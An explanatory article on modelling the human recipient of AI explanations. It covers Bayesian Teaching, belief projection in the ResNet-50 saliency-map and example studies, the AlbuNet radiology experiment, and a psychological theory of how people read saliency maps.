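# Models of the human explainee in explainable AI

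## What is a model of the explainee, and why would an explanation need one?

Explainable AI (XAI) is the field of research that tries to make the behaviour of AI systems understandable to people. Every explanation involves an *explainer*, the person or program that produces or selects it; an *explainee*, the person who receives it; and a *target system*, the AI system whose behaviour it explains. A model of the explainee, or *explainee model*, is a formal or computational description of what the explainee believes and how explanations change those beliefs.

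Such a model matters because an explanation works by changing what somebody believes, and what they believe afterwards depends partly on what they believed before. *Mitigating belief projection in explainable artificial intelligence via Bayesian Teaching* (Yang, Vong and colleagues, 2021) reports an experiment in which people predicted how ResNet-50, a neural network that sorts photographs into categories, would classify photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images. ResNet-50 classifies one photograph of a barn as a flagpole. To explain this output, the researchers used a *saliency map*, an image overlay that marks the regions that most influenced the target system's output. The map gives more weight to the weathervane than to the building.

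Suppose a reader has to say whether the network answered "barn" or "flagpole". She sees a barn, so at first she expects the answer to be "barn". Then she looks at the map. She thinks a system that had recognised a barn would have relied on the walls and the roof, so she suspects a mistake and correctly answers "flagpole". A second reader associates weathervanes with barns, so the map makes him more confident that the answer is "barn". A third reader has already seen the network's output and learns nothing about it from the map.

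These readers are imaginary, but measurements of real people support the same conclusion. Across the experiment's 631 participants, saliency maps improved predictions when the network was wrong and worsened them when it was right. The maps were most useful for exposing errors in familiar categories, while example photographs helped most with correct classifications in unfamiliar ones. Seven separate raters scored familiarity, so the finding compares categories and does not show how much individual participants differed. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026) did compare people, in a user study of explanations that multimodal language models wrote for XAI visualisations. Frequent users of AI gained somewhat more trust from the explanations than infrequent users, but the effects were strongest among people who seldom used XAI tools. Those comparisons were exploratory, and participants rated their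 own trust and understanding, which may not match how well they could predict a system.

### What the explainee should learn

Saliency maps are a type of *feature attribution*, an explanation that scores each input feature by its contribution to the output. In a photograph the features are pixels or regions, and in a loan application they might be income and age. An *example-based explanation* shows cases from the system's training data, such as two barns and two flagpoles. Other explainers give a rule, a counterfactual (a changed input that would have produced a different output) or a small decision tree that imitates the system.

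*Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) defines an explanation as a function of the system's prediction and the input features behind it. The function takes no information about the reader, so two people who ask about the same case get the same explanation. The reader comes in only afterwards, as a decision-maker who may or may not make better decisions with the explanation.

Whatever its form, an explanation should improve the explainee's *mental model*, which is their picture of how the target system behaves. Because nobody can inspect a mental model directly, researchers often use *forward simulation*, a task in which a person predicts the system's output for a given input. *Fidelity* is the rate or probability with which the prediction matches the actual output. In the barn case, the answer with high fidelity is "flagpole", although the picture shows no flagpole.

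Everyday talk of "understanding AI" tends to blur the difference between a belief about the world (is this a barn?) and a belief about the AI (will it say "barn"?). A person can be excellent at judging one and poor at judging the other. Yang and colleagues describe an idealised participant who always knows the true category and always expects the network to agree. Expecting the AI to judge a case as one would oneself is called *belief projection*. Because the experiment included twice as many network errors as correct classifications, this participant would reach a fidelity of only 33%, compared with 50% for someone who tossed a coin.

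The belief an explanation should change depends on what the explanation is for. Yang, Folke and Shafto (2021), in *Abstraction, Validation, and Generalization for Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, contrast auditing with collaboration. They assume that an auditor already has access to the truth and needs an accurate picture of what the system will do, including its mistakes. If a doctor working with a diagnostic system knows less about a case than the system does, the explanation also has to bring the doctor closer to the correct diagnosis. A study that measures only fidelity cannot show whether an explanation does this.

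### An explanation as evidence

Probability theory can compactly describe how the three readers came to differ. The *prior* is the set of probabilities the explainee assigns to hypotheses about the target system before seeing the explanation. The *likelihood* is how probable the explainee thinks the explanation would be if a given hypothesis were true. Bayes' rule multiplies each hypothesis's prior by its likelihood, then rescales the results so that they add up to one. This gives the *posterior*, the probabilities the explainee assigns after seeing the explanation.

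Yang, Folke and Shafto (2022), in *A Psychological Theory of Explainability*, write the rule for saliency maps as follows, where *x* is the image, *e* the explanation and *c* the category that the system may have chosen:

$$P(c \mid e, x) = \frac{p(e \mid c, x)\,P(c \mid x)}{\sum_{c'} p(e \mid c', x)\,P(c' \mid x)}$$

The left-hand side is the posterior. On the right, $P(c \mid x)$ is the prior, $p(e \mid c, x)$ is the likelihood, and the denominator sums over all the categories, here "barn" and "flagpole".

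Some invented numbers can illustrate this for the reader who suspected a mistake. Before she sees the map, she gives "flagpole" a probability of 0.20 and "barn" 0.80. She thinks the probability of a map centred on the weathervane is 0.60 if the network's output was "flagpole" and 0.10 if it was "barn". Multiplying these by her prior probabilities gives 0.60 × 0.20 = 0.12 for "flagpole" and 0.10 × 0.80 = 0.08 for "barn". Dividing 0.12 by the sum, 0.20, gives a posterior of 0.60 for "flagpole", so after seeing such a map she thinks "flagpole" is slightly more likely than "barn".

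The same arithmetic yields quite different results for other readers of the same map:

| Reader | Prior for "flagpole" | Likelihood of the map if "flagpole" | Likelihood of the map if "barn" | Posterior for "flagpole" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expects a barn-recogniser to use the building | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| Takes a weathervane as a sign of a barn | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.06 |
| Sees no link between map and answer | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
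| Reads the map like the first reader, but is almost sure the network is right | 0.02 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| Has already seen the output | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 1.00 |

Two people can thus fail to learn for unrelated reasons. The reader with a prior of 0.02 interprets the map exactly as the first reader does and still answers "barn", so more evidence of the same kind would eventually persuade her, but it would push the weathervane reader further from the truth. An explainer who knows only that both answered wrongly cannot tell which of them more evidence would help.

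The likelihoods in the table describe how people read the map, and the software that draws it may work on different principles. A map can accurately record what drove the network and still mislead an explainee who has a mistaken idea of what such maps look like. Bayes' rule also describes how a consistent reasoner would combine prior and evidence, and experiments are needed to find out whether real people do the same.

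### Belief in older definitions of explanation

The idea that an explanation depends on what its recipient believes is older than XAI. In *A Pragmatic Approach to Explanations*, the philosopher Peter Gärdenfors argued that one can judge an explanation only relative to a "knowledge situation", not from its sentences alone. He gave the idea a probabilistic form in his book *Knowledge in Flux* (1988). The computer scientists Chajewska and Halpern describe and criticise that version in *Defining Explanation in Probabilistic Systems* (1997).

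Someone who asks why David has the flu already knows that he has it. The probability of the flu, for that person, stands at 1 and no answer can raise it. Gärdenfors therefore steps back to a *contracted* state of belief, as close as possible to the present one but without the belief that David has the flu. A statement X explains a fact E for this person under two conditions:

- learning X would make E more probable in the contracted state, or $\Pr_E^-(E \mid X) > \Pr_E^-(E)$;
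- the person does not already know X, or $\Pr(X) < 1$ in the present state.

"David played with Sara, who has the flu" passes both tests for someone who did not know Sara was ill. In Gärdenfors' own example, a Mr Johansson has lung cancer. A close friend knows that Johansson worked in asbestos manufacturing for years but may not know what asbestos does, so the useful answer is that 70% of people who work with asbestos develop lung cancer (a figure given only as part of the example). Someone who knows about asbestos but not about Johansson's job needs to hear about the job, and someone who knows neither fact needs to hear both.

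Gärdenfors' first condition carries over rather well to forward simulation, because a participant who has not yet heard the network's answer is in something like the contracted state. The saliency map meets the condition for the reader whose probability of "flagpole" rises from 0.20 to 0.60, but it does not explain the network's answer for the reader whose probability falls to 0.06.

Chajewska and Halpern found serious gaps in the definition. Under it, "David has the flu and the coin landed heads" is a perfect explanation of David's flu, because it makes the flu certain. A symptom also counts as an explanation of the disease that causes it, because learning of the symptom makes the disease more probable. They also objected to measuring an explanation's power by the difference between the two probabilities, and preferred the ratio. A rise from 0.500001 to 0.51 and one from 0.000001 to 0.01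 have about the same difference, although the second multiplies the probability ten thousand times. XAI studies that report how many percentage points an explanation adds to fidelity in effect use the difference.

Halpern and Pearl, in *Causes and Explanations* (2005), kept Gärdenfors' dependence on belief but replaced raised probability with causation. They describe the world by a causal model: a set of equations that fix how some variables determine others, and from which one can work out what would have happened had a variable taken another value. A *context* settles the background facts. In the simplest version the person knows the causal model, and their state of belief is the set of contexts they consider possible. A statement then explains a fact relative to that set if it meets four conditions, which Halpern and Pearl label EX1 to EX4:

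- EX1: the fact holds in every context the person considers possible, so the person takes it as established.
- EX2: in every such context where the statement is true, it is a sufficient cause of the fact.
- EX3: the statement is minimal, with no part that one could drop.
- EX4: the person considers possible at least one context where the statement is false and at least one where it is true.

Under EX4, something the person already knows cannot serve as an explanation. Their example is a forest fire that starts only if two arsonists both drop a match. If the person knows that nobody and nothing else could have started the fire, they can infer from the fire that both did it, and there is nothing left to explain. If, as far as the person knows, lightning or a campfire could also have been responsible, then "both arsonists dropped matches" is an explanation, but naming only one of them is not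 enough. Oxygen was also necessary for the fire, but it doesn't explain the fire to anyone who already knows there was oxygen in the air.

People often say "that explains it!" about a fact they have just learned, even though they now know it. Halpern and Pearl answer that the fact explains the event relative to what the person believed before learning it. Under a later version of the definition, which *Mathematical Explanations* (2024) uses, a known fact can count as an explanation, but only as a trivial one.

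The causal requirement rules out mere symptoms as explanations. A falling barometer makes rain more probable without causing it, so it has no explanatory power on Halpern and Pearl's measure. Forward simulation is less demanding, because a participant can score well by noticing that a certain kind of map tends to accompany a certain output, without understanding why the network produces that output. High fidelity is therefore weaker evidence of understanding than it may seem.

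Current work on systems that explain themselves still includes the recipient in the definition of an explanation. *Behavior-Driven Explainability* (2026) adopts a framework in which an addressee needs an explanation when their model and beliefs do not account for something they observe. The explanation is whatever lets them account for it when added to those beliefs. Research on human conversation supports the same view. In his review *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, Miller (2017) drew on more than 250 social science publications and concluded that people present explanations "relative to the explainer's beliefs about the explainee's beliefs". He also complained that most XAI research relied on the researchers' own intuition of what makes an explanation good.

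### The reader that a method assumes

Even an explainer built without an explicit model of the explainee can end up with assumptions about the reader. Chajewska and Halpern treated the user's knowledge as identical to the system's, called the assumption unrealistic, and left a proper model of the user for later. Yang, Folke and Shafto claim more generally that "all XAI methods have a learner model, explicit or implicit". *Learner model* is their term for the explainee model, which assigns a probability to the belief the explainer wants to convey, given the explanation.

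They support the claim by analyzing six existing methods. RISE, which produces saliency maps, hides parts of an image at random and records how the target system's output changes. The target system itself is the learner that draws a conclusion from the partly hidden image, so the method in effect assumes a reader who interprets an image as the network does. LIME approximates the system near one input with a linear model, a weighted sum of features, and presents the features that have positive weights. It implicitly assumes that the reader can easily work out the right decision boundary from the weights.

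The most common implicit assumption is that shorter explanations are clearer. Many methods search for an explanation that is faithful to the target system and penalise length, for instance by favouring shallow decision trees over deep ones. In the formal scheme of Yang, Folke and Shafto, this penalty is separate from the learner model, but it still rests on the assumption that people cope better with less, which is often true. However, the penalty does not depend on what anybody will conclude from the explanation. Two saliency maps of equal size, one over the weathervane and one over the barn door, incur the same penalty but lead the first reader above to opposite answers.

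Yang and colleagues (2022) add that the effect of brevity can vary with the reader's expertise, the task and the presentation, and that a shorter explanation often expresses less. They argue that an explicit explainee model would make the penalty unnecessary because it directly targets what the person infers. That holds only if the model is accurate and accounts for the effort of reading. A poor model of inference could easily do worse than a simple preference for brevity.

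Six methods are too few to establish a claim about all methods, and one can read almost any formula as assuming an imaginary learner. A developer might fairly reply that a method only has to describe the target system correctly, however readers respond, as long as nobody has to use the description. But anyone who gives the description to a doctor or an auditor and expects a particular conclusion is assuming something about that person, and writing the assumption down makes it possible to test. Yang, Folke and Shafto propose testing a model of the explainee by comparing its responses with those of actual users before and after an explanation, including explanations that the model predicts will do harm.

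### What people use explainee models for

Researchers give these models three different jobs, and a model that does one of them well may be useless for another.

One job is **choosing explanations**. The explainer tries candidates on the model and presents the one that brings the modelled person closest to the intended belief. Bayesian Teaching, the method behind the barn experiment, does this with a probabilistic learner. Model reconciliation does something similar in planning systems, which explain a plan by correcting a person's picture of the task. *SNAPE-PM* (2025) describes an explainer that keeps a "partner model" of the explainee and revises it from feedback. The partner model shapes a Markov decision process, a mathematical framework for choosing actions step by step, which selects the next move in the explanation. For this job the model has to rank the candidates correctly. If it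 gives two maps a 90% and a 70% chance of success when the true rates are 60% and 50%, the explainer still picks the better map.

The same model would fail at **predicting people**, where the percentages themselves have to be right. A developer can use such predictions to catch a bad explanation before it reaches anyone. In a 2022 experiment by Yang and colleagues, saliency maps lowered fidelity on 33 of 89 images, so an explainee model that predicts only improvements would miss more than a third of the cases.

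The third job is **evaluating explanations**, with the model as a substitute for a user study. *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (2026), for example, is about multimodal language models as *surrogate participants*, programs that take the place of human participants in a study. The model has to reproduce the differences that people would show between explanation methods, and its starting beliefs matter as much as how it learns. Yang, Folke and Shafto point out that an explanation cannot produce a measurable gain in someone who already holds the target belief. A surrogate that knows the target system too well would therefore make a helpful explanation look worthless. Using the same model to choose and evaluate explanations also risks circularity. If an explainer picks the saliency map that works best on an explainee model, that map will score well on the same model whether or not it helps people, so the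 evaluation needs a different model or, better, human participants.

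## How can explanations be chosen by modelling the person as a Bayesian learner?

In Bayesian Teaching, a developer chooses a conclusion that the explainee should reach about the target system. The explainer then uses a probabilistic model of the explainee to estimate how likely they are to reach that conclusion from each candidate explanation, and favours the explanations that make it likely.

The method grew out of research on how people teach one another. *A rational account of pedagogical reasoning* (Shafto, Goodman and Griffiths, 2014) models how a teacher who knows a concept chooses examples for a learner. The model predicts which examples the teacher should choose and what the learner should infer from them. It fitted the data well in all three of the paper's experiments, which covered concepts based on rules, prototypes and causal structure. In XAI, a program takes the teacher's place,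 and the person learns a fact about an AI system, such as how a network will label a photograph.

### The selection rule

In their framework paper of October 2021, Yang and colleagues divide the method into four components:

- The *target inference*, $\Theta$, is what the explainee should come to believe about the target system. It can be as narrow as one output ("flagpole" for this photograph) or as broad as the system's parameters.
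- The *explanation*, $x$, is what the explainee sees. It comes from a fixed pool of candidates, $\Omega$.
- The *explainee model*, $P_L(\Theta \mid x)$, gives the probability that the learner reaches the target inference after seeing $x$.
- The *explainer model*, $P_T(x \mid \Theta)$, gives the probability of selecting $x$ in order to convey $\Theta$.

One formula connects them:

$$P_T(x \mid \Theta) = \frac{P_L(\Theta \mid x)\,P(x)}{\sum_{x' \in \Omega} P_L(\Theta \mid x')\,P(x')}$$

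The term $P(x)$ is the explanation's prior, the weight a candidate has before anyone considers what the explainee would learn from it. A developer can use it to favour explanations that are short or easy to produce. The explainee's own starting beliefs belong in $P_L$, not in $P(x)$.

Suppose an explainer can show any of three sets of example photographs, all equally available. With set A the learner reaches the target inference with probability 0.9, with set B 0.6, and with set C 0.3. The three numbers add up to 1.8, and dividing each by 1.8 gives the selection probabilities. If set A takes longer to look through, the developer might give it a prior of 0.2 and the other two 0.4 each, and set B then becomes the most probable choice:

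| Example set | Learner reaches the target | Selected, with equal priors | Selected, with priors of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.33 | 0.44 |
| C | 0.3 | 0.17 | 0.22 |

An explainer that samples from the equal-prior column shows the worst set about one time in six. The learner then reaches the target 70% of the time on average, compared with 90% if the explainer always shows set A. Finding the best explanation only requires taking the maximum, without computing the denominator. Sampling helps show how close the other sets come to the best one.

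Selection probabilities only show how the candidate sets compare with each other. Three sets that brought the learner to the target with probabilities of 0.09, 0.06 and 0.03 would also get 0.50, 0.33 and 0.17, although none of them would teach the learner much. A developer has to look at $P_L$ itself to find out whether the best set is any good. The procedure also depends on the accuracy of $P_L$, and Yang and colleagues warn that an inaccurate explainee model produces unreliable and confusing explanations. They also assume a passive recipient who never asks questions, though they say the framework could accommodate one who does.

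### The 2021 experiment on image classification

The main test of the method is the experiment behind the barn and flagpole example, which Yang and colleagues published in *Scientific Reports* in May 2021. To choose examples, they needed a version of the target system, ResNet-50, that could learn two categories from a few photographs and give its answer as a probability. They therefore replaced the network's last layer with probabilistic linear discriminant analysis (PLDA), a statistical method that treats each category as a bell-shaped cloud of points in the space of image features. The resulting network, ResNet-50-PLDA, supplied the labels that participants had to predict and also served as the explainee model.

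On each trial the explainee model receives the target image and four examples, two from the category that the network chose and two from the alternative. It converts all five images into feature vectors with ResNet-50. Then it calculates how probable the target image would be as a further member of each category, given the two examples, and compares the results:

$$f_L = \frac{p_{\text{chosen}}}{p_{\text{chosen}} + p_{\text{other}}}$$

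Here $p_{\text{chosen}}$ is the probability density of the target image given the two examples from the network's chosen category, and $p_{\text{other}}$ is its density given the two from the alternative. With invented densities of 0.08 given the two flagpoles and 0.02 given the two barns, $f_L$ is 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.02) = 0.8. Yang and colleagues call $f_L$ *simulated explainee fidelity*, the probability that the explainee model gives the same label as the target system after seeing these four examples.

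Each trial had about 10<sup>11</sup> possible sets of four, and the researchers found that a random sample of about a million usually covered the full range of $f_L$. Every set had the same prior, so only $f_L$ distinguished them. The researchers used sets with $f_L$ above 0.8 for the "helpful" conditions and sets with $f_L$ spread evenly between 0 and 1 for the "random" conditions. The name "random" is a little misleading, because about half of those sets would have pushed the explainee model towards the wrong label.

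The researchers made the saliency maps by the same principle, with pixels in place of examples and the unmodified ResNet-50 as the learner. The procedure differs from RISE only in how it draws the random masks. For each image, they averaged 1,000 masks, giving more weight to those under which the network's label was more probable. They averaged the masks rather than using the single best one because a photograph of seven goldfish is recognisable from any one of them, but a useful map should show all seven.

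The experiment combined two kinds of category name (specific or generic) with three example options (helpful, random or none) and three map options (either of two styles, or none). The researchers dropped the three combinations with generic names and no examples, because people would have had to guess, which left 15 conditions. They recruited 656 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for paid online tasks, and excluded 25 who answered too quickly. The remaining 631 each saw 150 photographs and, without feedback, chose which of two labels "the robot" would give each one. The network had labelled 50 of the photographs correctly and 100 wrongly.

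The main comparison was between 76 people who saw only the photograph and the two category names, and 66 who also saw helpful examples and saliency maps. In the table, *sensitivity* is fidelity on the photographs the network got right, and *specificity* is fidelity on those it got wrong. The last two rows are ideal cases for comparison.

| | Fidelity | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
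| Control group, no explanation | 49.8% | 85.3% | 32.5% |
| Full explanation | 55.0% | 78.9% | 44.0% |
| Perfect belief projection | 33% | 100% | 0% |
| Coin toss | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The explanations added about five percentage points to overall fidelity. People spotted more of the network's errors but also doubted it more often when it was right.

The size and even the direction of the overall effect depend on the share of photographs the network gets wrong. If each group kept its sensitivity and specificity with a network that was right 90% of the time, the control group would score about 80% and the group with explanations about 75%. By the same arithmetic, explanations raise overall fidelity only when the network errs on more than about 36% of cases. These figures are not a forecast, because people might well respond differently if errors were rare. Still, an auditor looking for errors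 has more reason to welcome the result than someone who uses a reliable system every day.

### Evidence that people project their beliefs

Overall, the control group did no better than chance, but its members were not guessing. They chose the true category for 85.3% of the photographs that the network got right and 67.5% of those it got wrong. The average over all photographs was about 73%, roughly midway between the 50% expected from guessing and the 100% expected from perfect belief projection, so any projection was partial. The lean towards the true label agrees with psychological research, cited by Yang and colleagues, which finds that in many social prediction tasks people start from their own preferences and judgements when predicting somebody else's.

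Familiarity provides a further test of whether people project their own judgement onto the network. If they do, they will predict the true label most firmly where they find the categories easy to tell apart, so they should do better on familiar categories when the network is right and worse when it is wrong. Both effects appeared, with regression coefficients of 1.10 and -0.92 in log-odds. Going from a pair of categories that none of the raters knew to a pair that all of them knew multiplied the odds of a correct prediction by about 3 when the network was right and by about 0.4 when it was wrong. General carelessness would not explain the second effect, because it would not make people worse on the categories they know best.

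The maps and examples both weakened the influence of familiarity, as one would expect if explanations help people separate their own judgement from the network's. But the researchers never asked participants what they saw in a photograph. They used the true label instead, reasoning that people usually classify such images well.

A simpler possible explanation of these results is that participants assumed the network was accurate. Someone who assumes this will also answer with her own best guess at the truth, most consistently for familiar categories, so two-choice predictions cannot easily distinguish this assumption from belief projection. The instructions said that the robot "sometimes makes mistakes", but this would hardly lead people to expect a system that is wrong two times out of three. Telling people the error rate might be enough if they only overestimate the network's accuracy,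 but people who project their own judgement also need to learn where the network's classifications differ from their own.

### Maps and examples did different work

Saliency maps contributed much more to the improvement than examples did. Across all conditions, saliency maps increased fidelity for the network's errors (coefficient 0.43) but reduced it for its correct answers (-0.56). Examples had no significant effect on fidelity in either case when the researchers compared all the conditions with examples to all those without.

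Helpful sets of examples produced higher fidelity than random sets when the network was right (0.77), but when it was wrong the difference was small and not significant (0.06, p = 0.08). Many of the random sets were misleading, so this comparison probably exaggerates how much careful selection would improve on ordinary examples.

The gain in the main comparison came entirely from errors, so the saliency maps probably produced most of it. This weakens the support for choosing examples with an explainee model, because the maps do not depend on the model of how a person learns from four photographs. RISE can produce nearly the same maps without a model of the learner.

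In a second study, 74 people saw two pairs of examples and chose the pair that they thought had influenced the network's classification more. They chose the pair that the method rated helpful over a random pair 53% of the time, and over a deliberately misleading pair 64% of the time. Both preferences were statistically reliable, and stronger for unfamiliar categories. However, 53% is only slightly better than chance, and the examples that people think influenced a network may not help them predict it.

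### How well the explainee model predicted people

Yang and colleagues conclude that their method is "well-calibrated to human users" and can distinguish helpful explanations from harmful ones. Their main evidence comes from the 419 participants who saw examples. After allowing for the difficulty of the categories, simulated explainee fidelity predicted human fidelity when the network was right (β = 0.77) but not when it was wrong (β = -0.01, p = 0.89). The model could therefore rank sets of examples in cases where most people already expected the right answer. It could not usefully rank them for the network's errors, which made up two-thirds of the trials and are what an auditor most needs to anticipate.

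Calibration in the usual sense also requires the percentages to be right. Every helpful set in this experiment had a simulated explainee fidelity above 0.8, but people who saw those sets with saliency maps matched the network only 55% of the time, and only 44% of the time when the network was wrong. A developer who relied on the model's probabilities would have greatly overestimated what people had learned.

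The researchers justify their explainee model partly by evidence that people and the network find the same categories difficult. They chose ResNet-50's architecture because it reproduces the labels that people give to images well. When the network classified an image correctly, people in the control group also picked the true label more often for categories on which the network was accurate. When the network was wrong, this relationship reversed. The researchers describe this as a special case, in which the network misclassifies the photograph although it is usually accurate on the category it names.

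This is reasonable evidence that some of the same categories are hard for both people and the network, which makes the network a more plausible stand-in for a human viewer than an arbitrary classifier. It does not show that people and the network learn from examples in the same way.

A more specific problem is that the explainee model had the same architecture and parameters as the target system, so it represented every photograph with the same features. When those features make a barn resemble a flagpole, a suitable pair of flagpole pictures can lead the explainee model to make the same error as the target system. A person sees a barn, and four more pictures of barns and flagpoles are unlikely to change that.

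The formula for $f_L$ also gives the two categories equal weight at the start, so the explainee model omits people's tendency, found in the experiment, to expect the true label from the network. A rough calculation can add this prior. An $f_L$ of 0.8 amounts to four-to-one evidence for the network's label. If the prior is the control group's 32.5% fidelity on the network's errors, Bayes' rule gives a posterior of about 66%, which is lower than 80% but still well above the 44% that people achieved. When the network was right, the same calculation raises 85.3% to about 96%, whereas fidelity in the full-explanation group fell to 78.9%. The calculation is only indicative, because the figures are group averages and the participants also saw maps. It suggests that adding belief projection would repair part of the model but leave its account of learning in doubt.

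Yang and colleagues were more cautious in their 2022 paper. They wrote that the earlier model predicted people's judgements qualitatively, but that its predictions "only weakly correlate with the human data". They also acknowledged that the earlier model left out their own idea that people reason about an AI as they would about another agent. They had some reason to stress its weakness, because they were proposing a replacement theory, in which people compare a saliency map with the one they would have drawn themselves. Nevertheless, the 2021 regression results support their later judgement.

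### Repeats with other images

Later experiments have replicated the belief-projection pattern but have given weaker support to the explainee model. In *Explainable AI for Natural Adversarial Images*, Folke, Li and colleagues (2021) tested 160 people on photographs that included *natural adversarial images*, which are unaltered pictures that people find easy to classify but a classifier confidently gets wrong. They used a different explainee model, in which only ResNet-50's last layer was probabilistic. The researchers derived the model's prior from the original network, and the model updated that prior on the four examples. For each photograph, they drew 200 candidate sets of examples and used the first one that led the model to give the network's label a probability above 0.8.

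Without explanations, people again predicted the network's correct answers far better than its errors. The regression coefficients imply that a typical participant would correctly predict about 26% of the errors on adversarial images. This rises to about 49% with saliency maps, 35% with examples, and 47% with both, so adding examples to a map brought no benefit. The paper describes the improvement from maps as about four times that from examples, but the ratio of its coefficients, 1.01 and 0.46, is closer to two. Every kind of explanation lowered fidelity on photographs that the network classified correctly.

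Examples helped people detect errors in this experiment, unlike in the main 2021 study. However, no group saw randomly chosen examples, so the improvement cannot be attributed to how the explainee model selected the examples.

Yang and colleagues (2022) repeated the test of belief projection with preregistered hypotheses and methods. The 41 control participants expected the network to be right on 73% of trials, although it had misclassified 59 of the 89 photographs. Showing saliency maps to 46 other participants raised fidelity by about 14 percentage points on the photographs the network misclassified and lowered it by about 3 points on those it classified correctly. The group that developed the method ran both follow-ups, using ResNet-50 and photographs from ImageNet or a related collection.

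### Radiologists and pneumothorax

In June 2021, the same group applied the method to medicine in *Explainable AI for medical imaging* (Folke, Yang and colleagues, 2021). They asked seven radiology residents and one medical student to work with AlbuNet, a neural network that detects pneumothorax, a condition in which air leaks into the space around the lung. AlbuNet estimates the probability that pneumothorax is present at each pixel of a chest X-ray. A second step then makes a positive diagnosis if enough pixels have high probabilities.

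Each explanation contained four other X-rays: a true positive, a true negative, a false positive and a false negative. The explainee model had the same structure as the target system, but the researchers trained its decision step on those four images alone. They drew 10,000 candidate sets for each case and chose at random from those that led the explainee model to AlbuNet's diagnosis with near certainty.

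In the first part of the experiment, the participants diagnosed an X-ray themselves, studied the four examples with their saliency maps, and then predicted AlbuNet's diagnosis. They predicted correctly on 6 of 8 cases on average, with a range of 5 to 7. AlbuNet had misdiagnosed half the cases, so an expert who always diagnosed correctly and predicted the same diagnosis from AlbuNet would have scored 4. The participants made many diagnostic errors themselves, so the researchers checked whether their predictions merely repeated their own diagnoses. The predictions still tracked AlbuNet's output after controlling for those diagnoses.

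The cause of this success is less clear. There was no group without explanations, and the participants learned after each prediction whether it was correct. They also saw AlbuNet's saliency map of the X-ray before they answered. In this study the map consisted of the pixel probabilities from which the system derives its diagnosis, so a participant could often predict that diagnosis by checking whether the map had a large bright area. A good score might show only that radiologists can read such a map.

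The second part tested whether the experts trusted the system in the right cases. They saw AlbuNet's diagnosis and decided whether to certify the system for similar images. They certified it in 46 of 64 cases where it was right and 25 of 64 where it was wrong. The researchers' model estimated that the odds of certification were about five times higher for correct diagnoses (odds ratio 5.12, 95% credible interval 2.21 to 10.72). The experts' decisions largely matched whether they agreed with the diagnosis, which they could judge without an explanation. In 16 of the 25 cases where they wrongly certified the system, they gave agreement with it as a reason.

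In the comparison most relevant to Bayesian Teaching, certification did not differ reliably between cases with a saliency map alone and cases with both a map and examples. Some written comments do suggest that the explanations prompted careful thought. For example, some respondents wrote that AlbuNet had reached the right diagnosis overall but had misjudged another part of the lung.

Folke and colleagues name the small sample and the restriction to one condition and one type of image as the main limitations, and they were planning studies of other diseases and scans. With eight participants, a modest benefit from the examples could easily have gone unnoticed. Their 2022 follow-up used everyday photographs again, so it adds no evidence about the medical result.

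### A comparison by another group

Rong, Qian and colleagues (2023), who were outside the original group, tested Bayesian Teaching in *I-CEE* and objected that it uses one explainee model for everybody. The 2021 data give this objection some support, because people who received explanations differed from one another more than people in the control group did. Rong and colleagues simulated two learners, one who classified objects by colour and one who classified them by shape. Examples that Bayesian Teaching had chosen for one learner worked about equally well for the other, which the researchers took as a sign that its explainee model could not represent the difference between them.

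In a study of 100 people, they then compared Bayesian Teaching with their own method, which estimates a person's expertise before choosing examples. On traffic signs, their method improved fidelity by 11.5% (p = 0.007). On bird species, the two methods did not differ significantly overall. For the six bird photographs that the classifier had mislabelled, the group with their method scored 46.3% and the Bayesian Teaching group scored 40.3%.

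The researchers first showed participants a simplified division into two classes, although the classifier used four, so that they would think like the simulated user for whom the explanations had been chosen. The comparison therefore did not reflect the participants' own differences in expertise. The result for traffic signs shows that Bayesian Teaching can do worse than a method that better matches a known starting point. Every group received an explanation, so the study cannot show whether Bayesian Teaching itself helped.

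## Can a psychological model predict what people conclude from an explanation?

The explainee model in Bayesian Teaching was an image classifier. In 2022, Yang and colleagues replaced it with a theory of how people read saliency maps. They proposed that people compare a map with the maps they themselves would give to justify each possible label. The closer the match for a label, the more the map counts in that label's favour.

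They could also have trained a machine-learning model to predict people's answers directly from the maps, but they argued that it would be a second black box, hard to debug and unreliable with unfamiliar explanations. A theory based on established psychology should work more reliably on new cases, if it describes what people do.

### Comparing the map with one's own

One photograph in the study shows a toaster, but ResNet-50 classified it as a quill. Participants had to say which of the two labels the network had chosen. Without an explanation, most would answer "toaster" because of belief projection, the expectation that the network classifies images as they would. The theory treats this expectation as the prior and updates it by Bayes' rule.

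The likelihood of a saliency map *e* for a photograph *x* depends on how closely the map resembles the *projected map*, $e^P_c$, which is the map that people would give for label *c*:

$$p(e \mid c, x) = \lambda \exp\left[-\lambda\left(1 - \mathrm{sim}(e, e^P_c)\right)\right]$$

The only free parameter, $\lambda$, sets how fast the likelihood falls as the two maps become less alike. Their resemblance is the cosine similarity, calculated over all pixels *i*:

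$$\mathrm{sim}(e, e^P_c) = \frac{\sum_i e_i\, e^P_{c,i}}{\sqrt{\sum_i e_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (e^P_{c,i})^2}}$$

Cosine similarity is 1 when two maps have the same pattern of emphasis and 0 when they do not overlap at all.

An invented picture with only four regions can illustrate the calculation. It contains a toaster, a feathery shape, a worktop and a wall, to which the network's map gives weights of 0.26, 0.77, 1 and 0. The square root of the sum of their squares is 1.29. If people would mark only the toaster to justify "toaster", the similarity for that label is 0.26 / 1.29, or about 0.2. If they would mark only the feathery shape to justify "quill", the similarity for "quill" is 0.77 / 1.29, or about 0.6. With $\lambda$ = 5 and a prior of 0.7 for "toaster", the theory gives:

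| | Toaster | Quill |
|---|---|---|
| Prior | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| Similarity to the projected map | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Likelihood | 0.092 | 0.677 |
| Prior × likelihood | 0.064 | 0.203 |
| Posterior | 0.24 | 0.76 |

The map has changed the reader's mind. The size of the change depends on $\lambda$, which is in effect the weight people give to the map. The posterior for "quill" would be 0.39 with $\lambda$ = 1 and 0.96 with $\lambda$ = 10.

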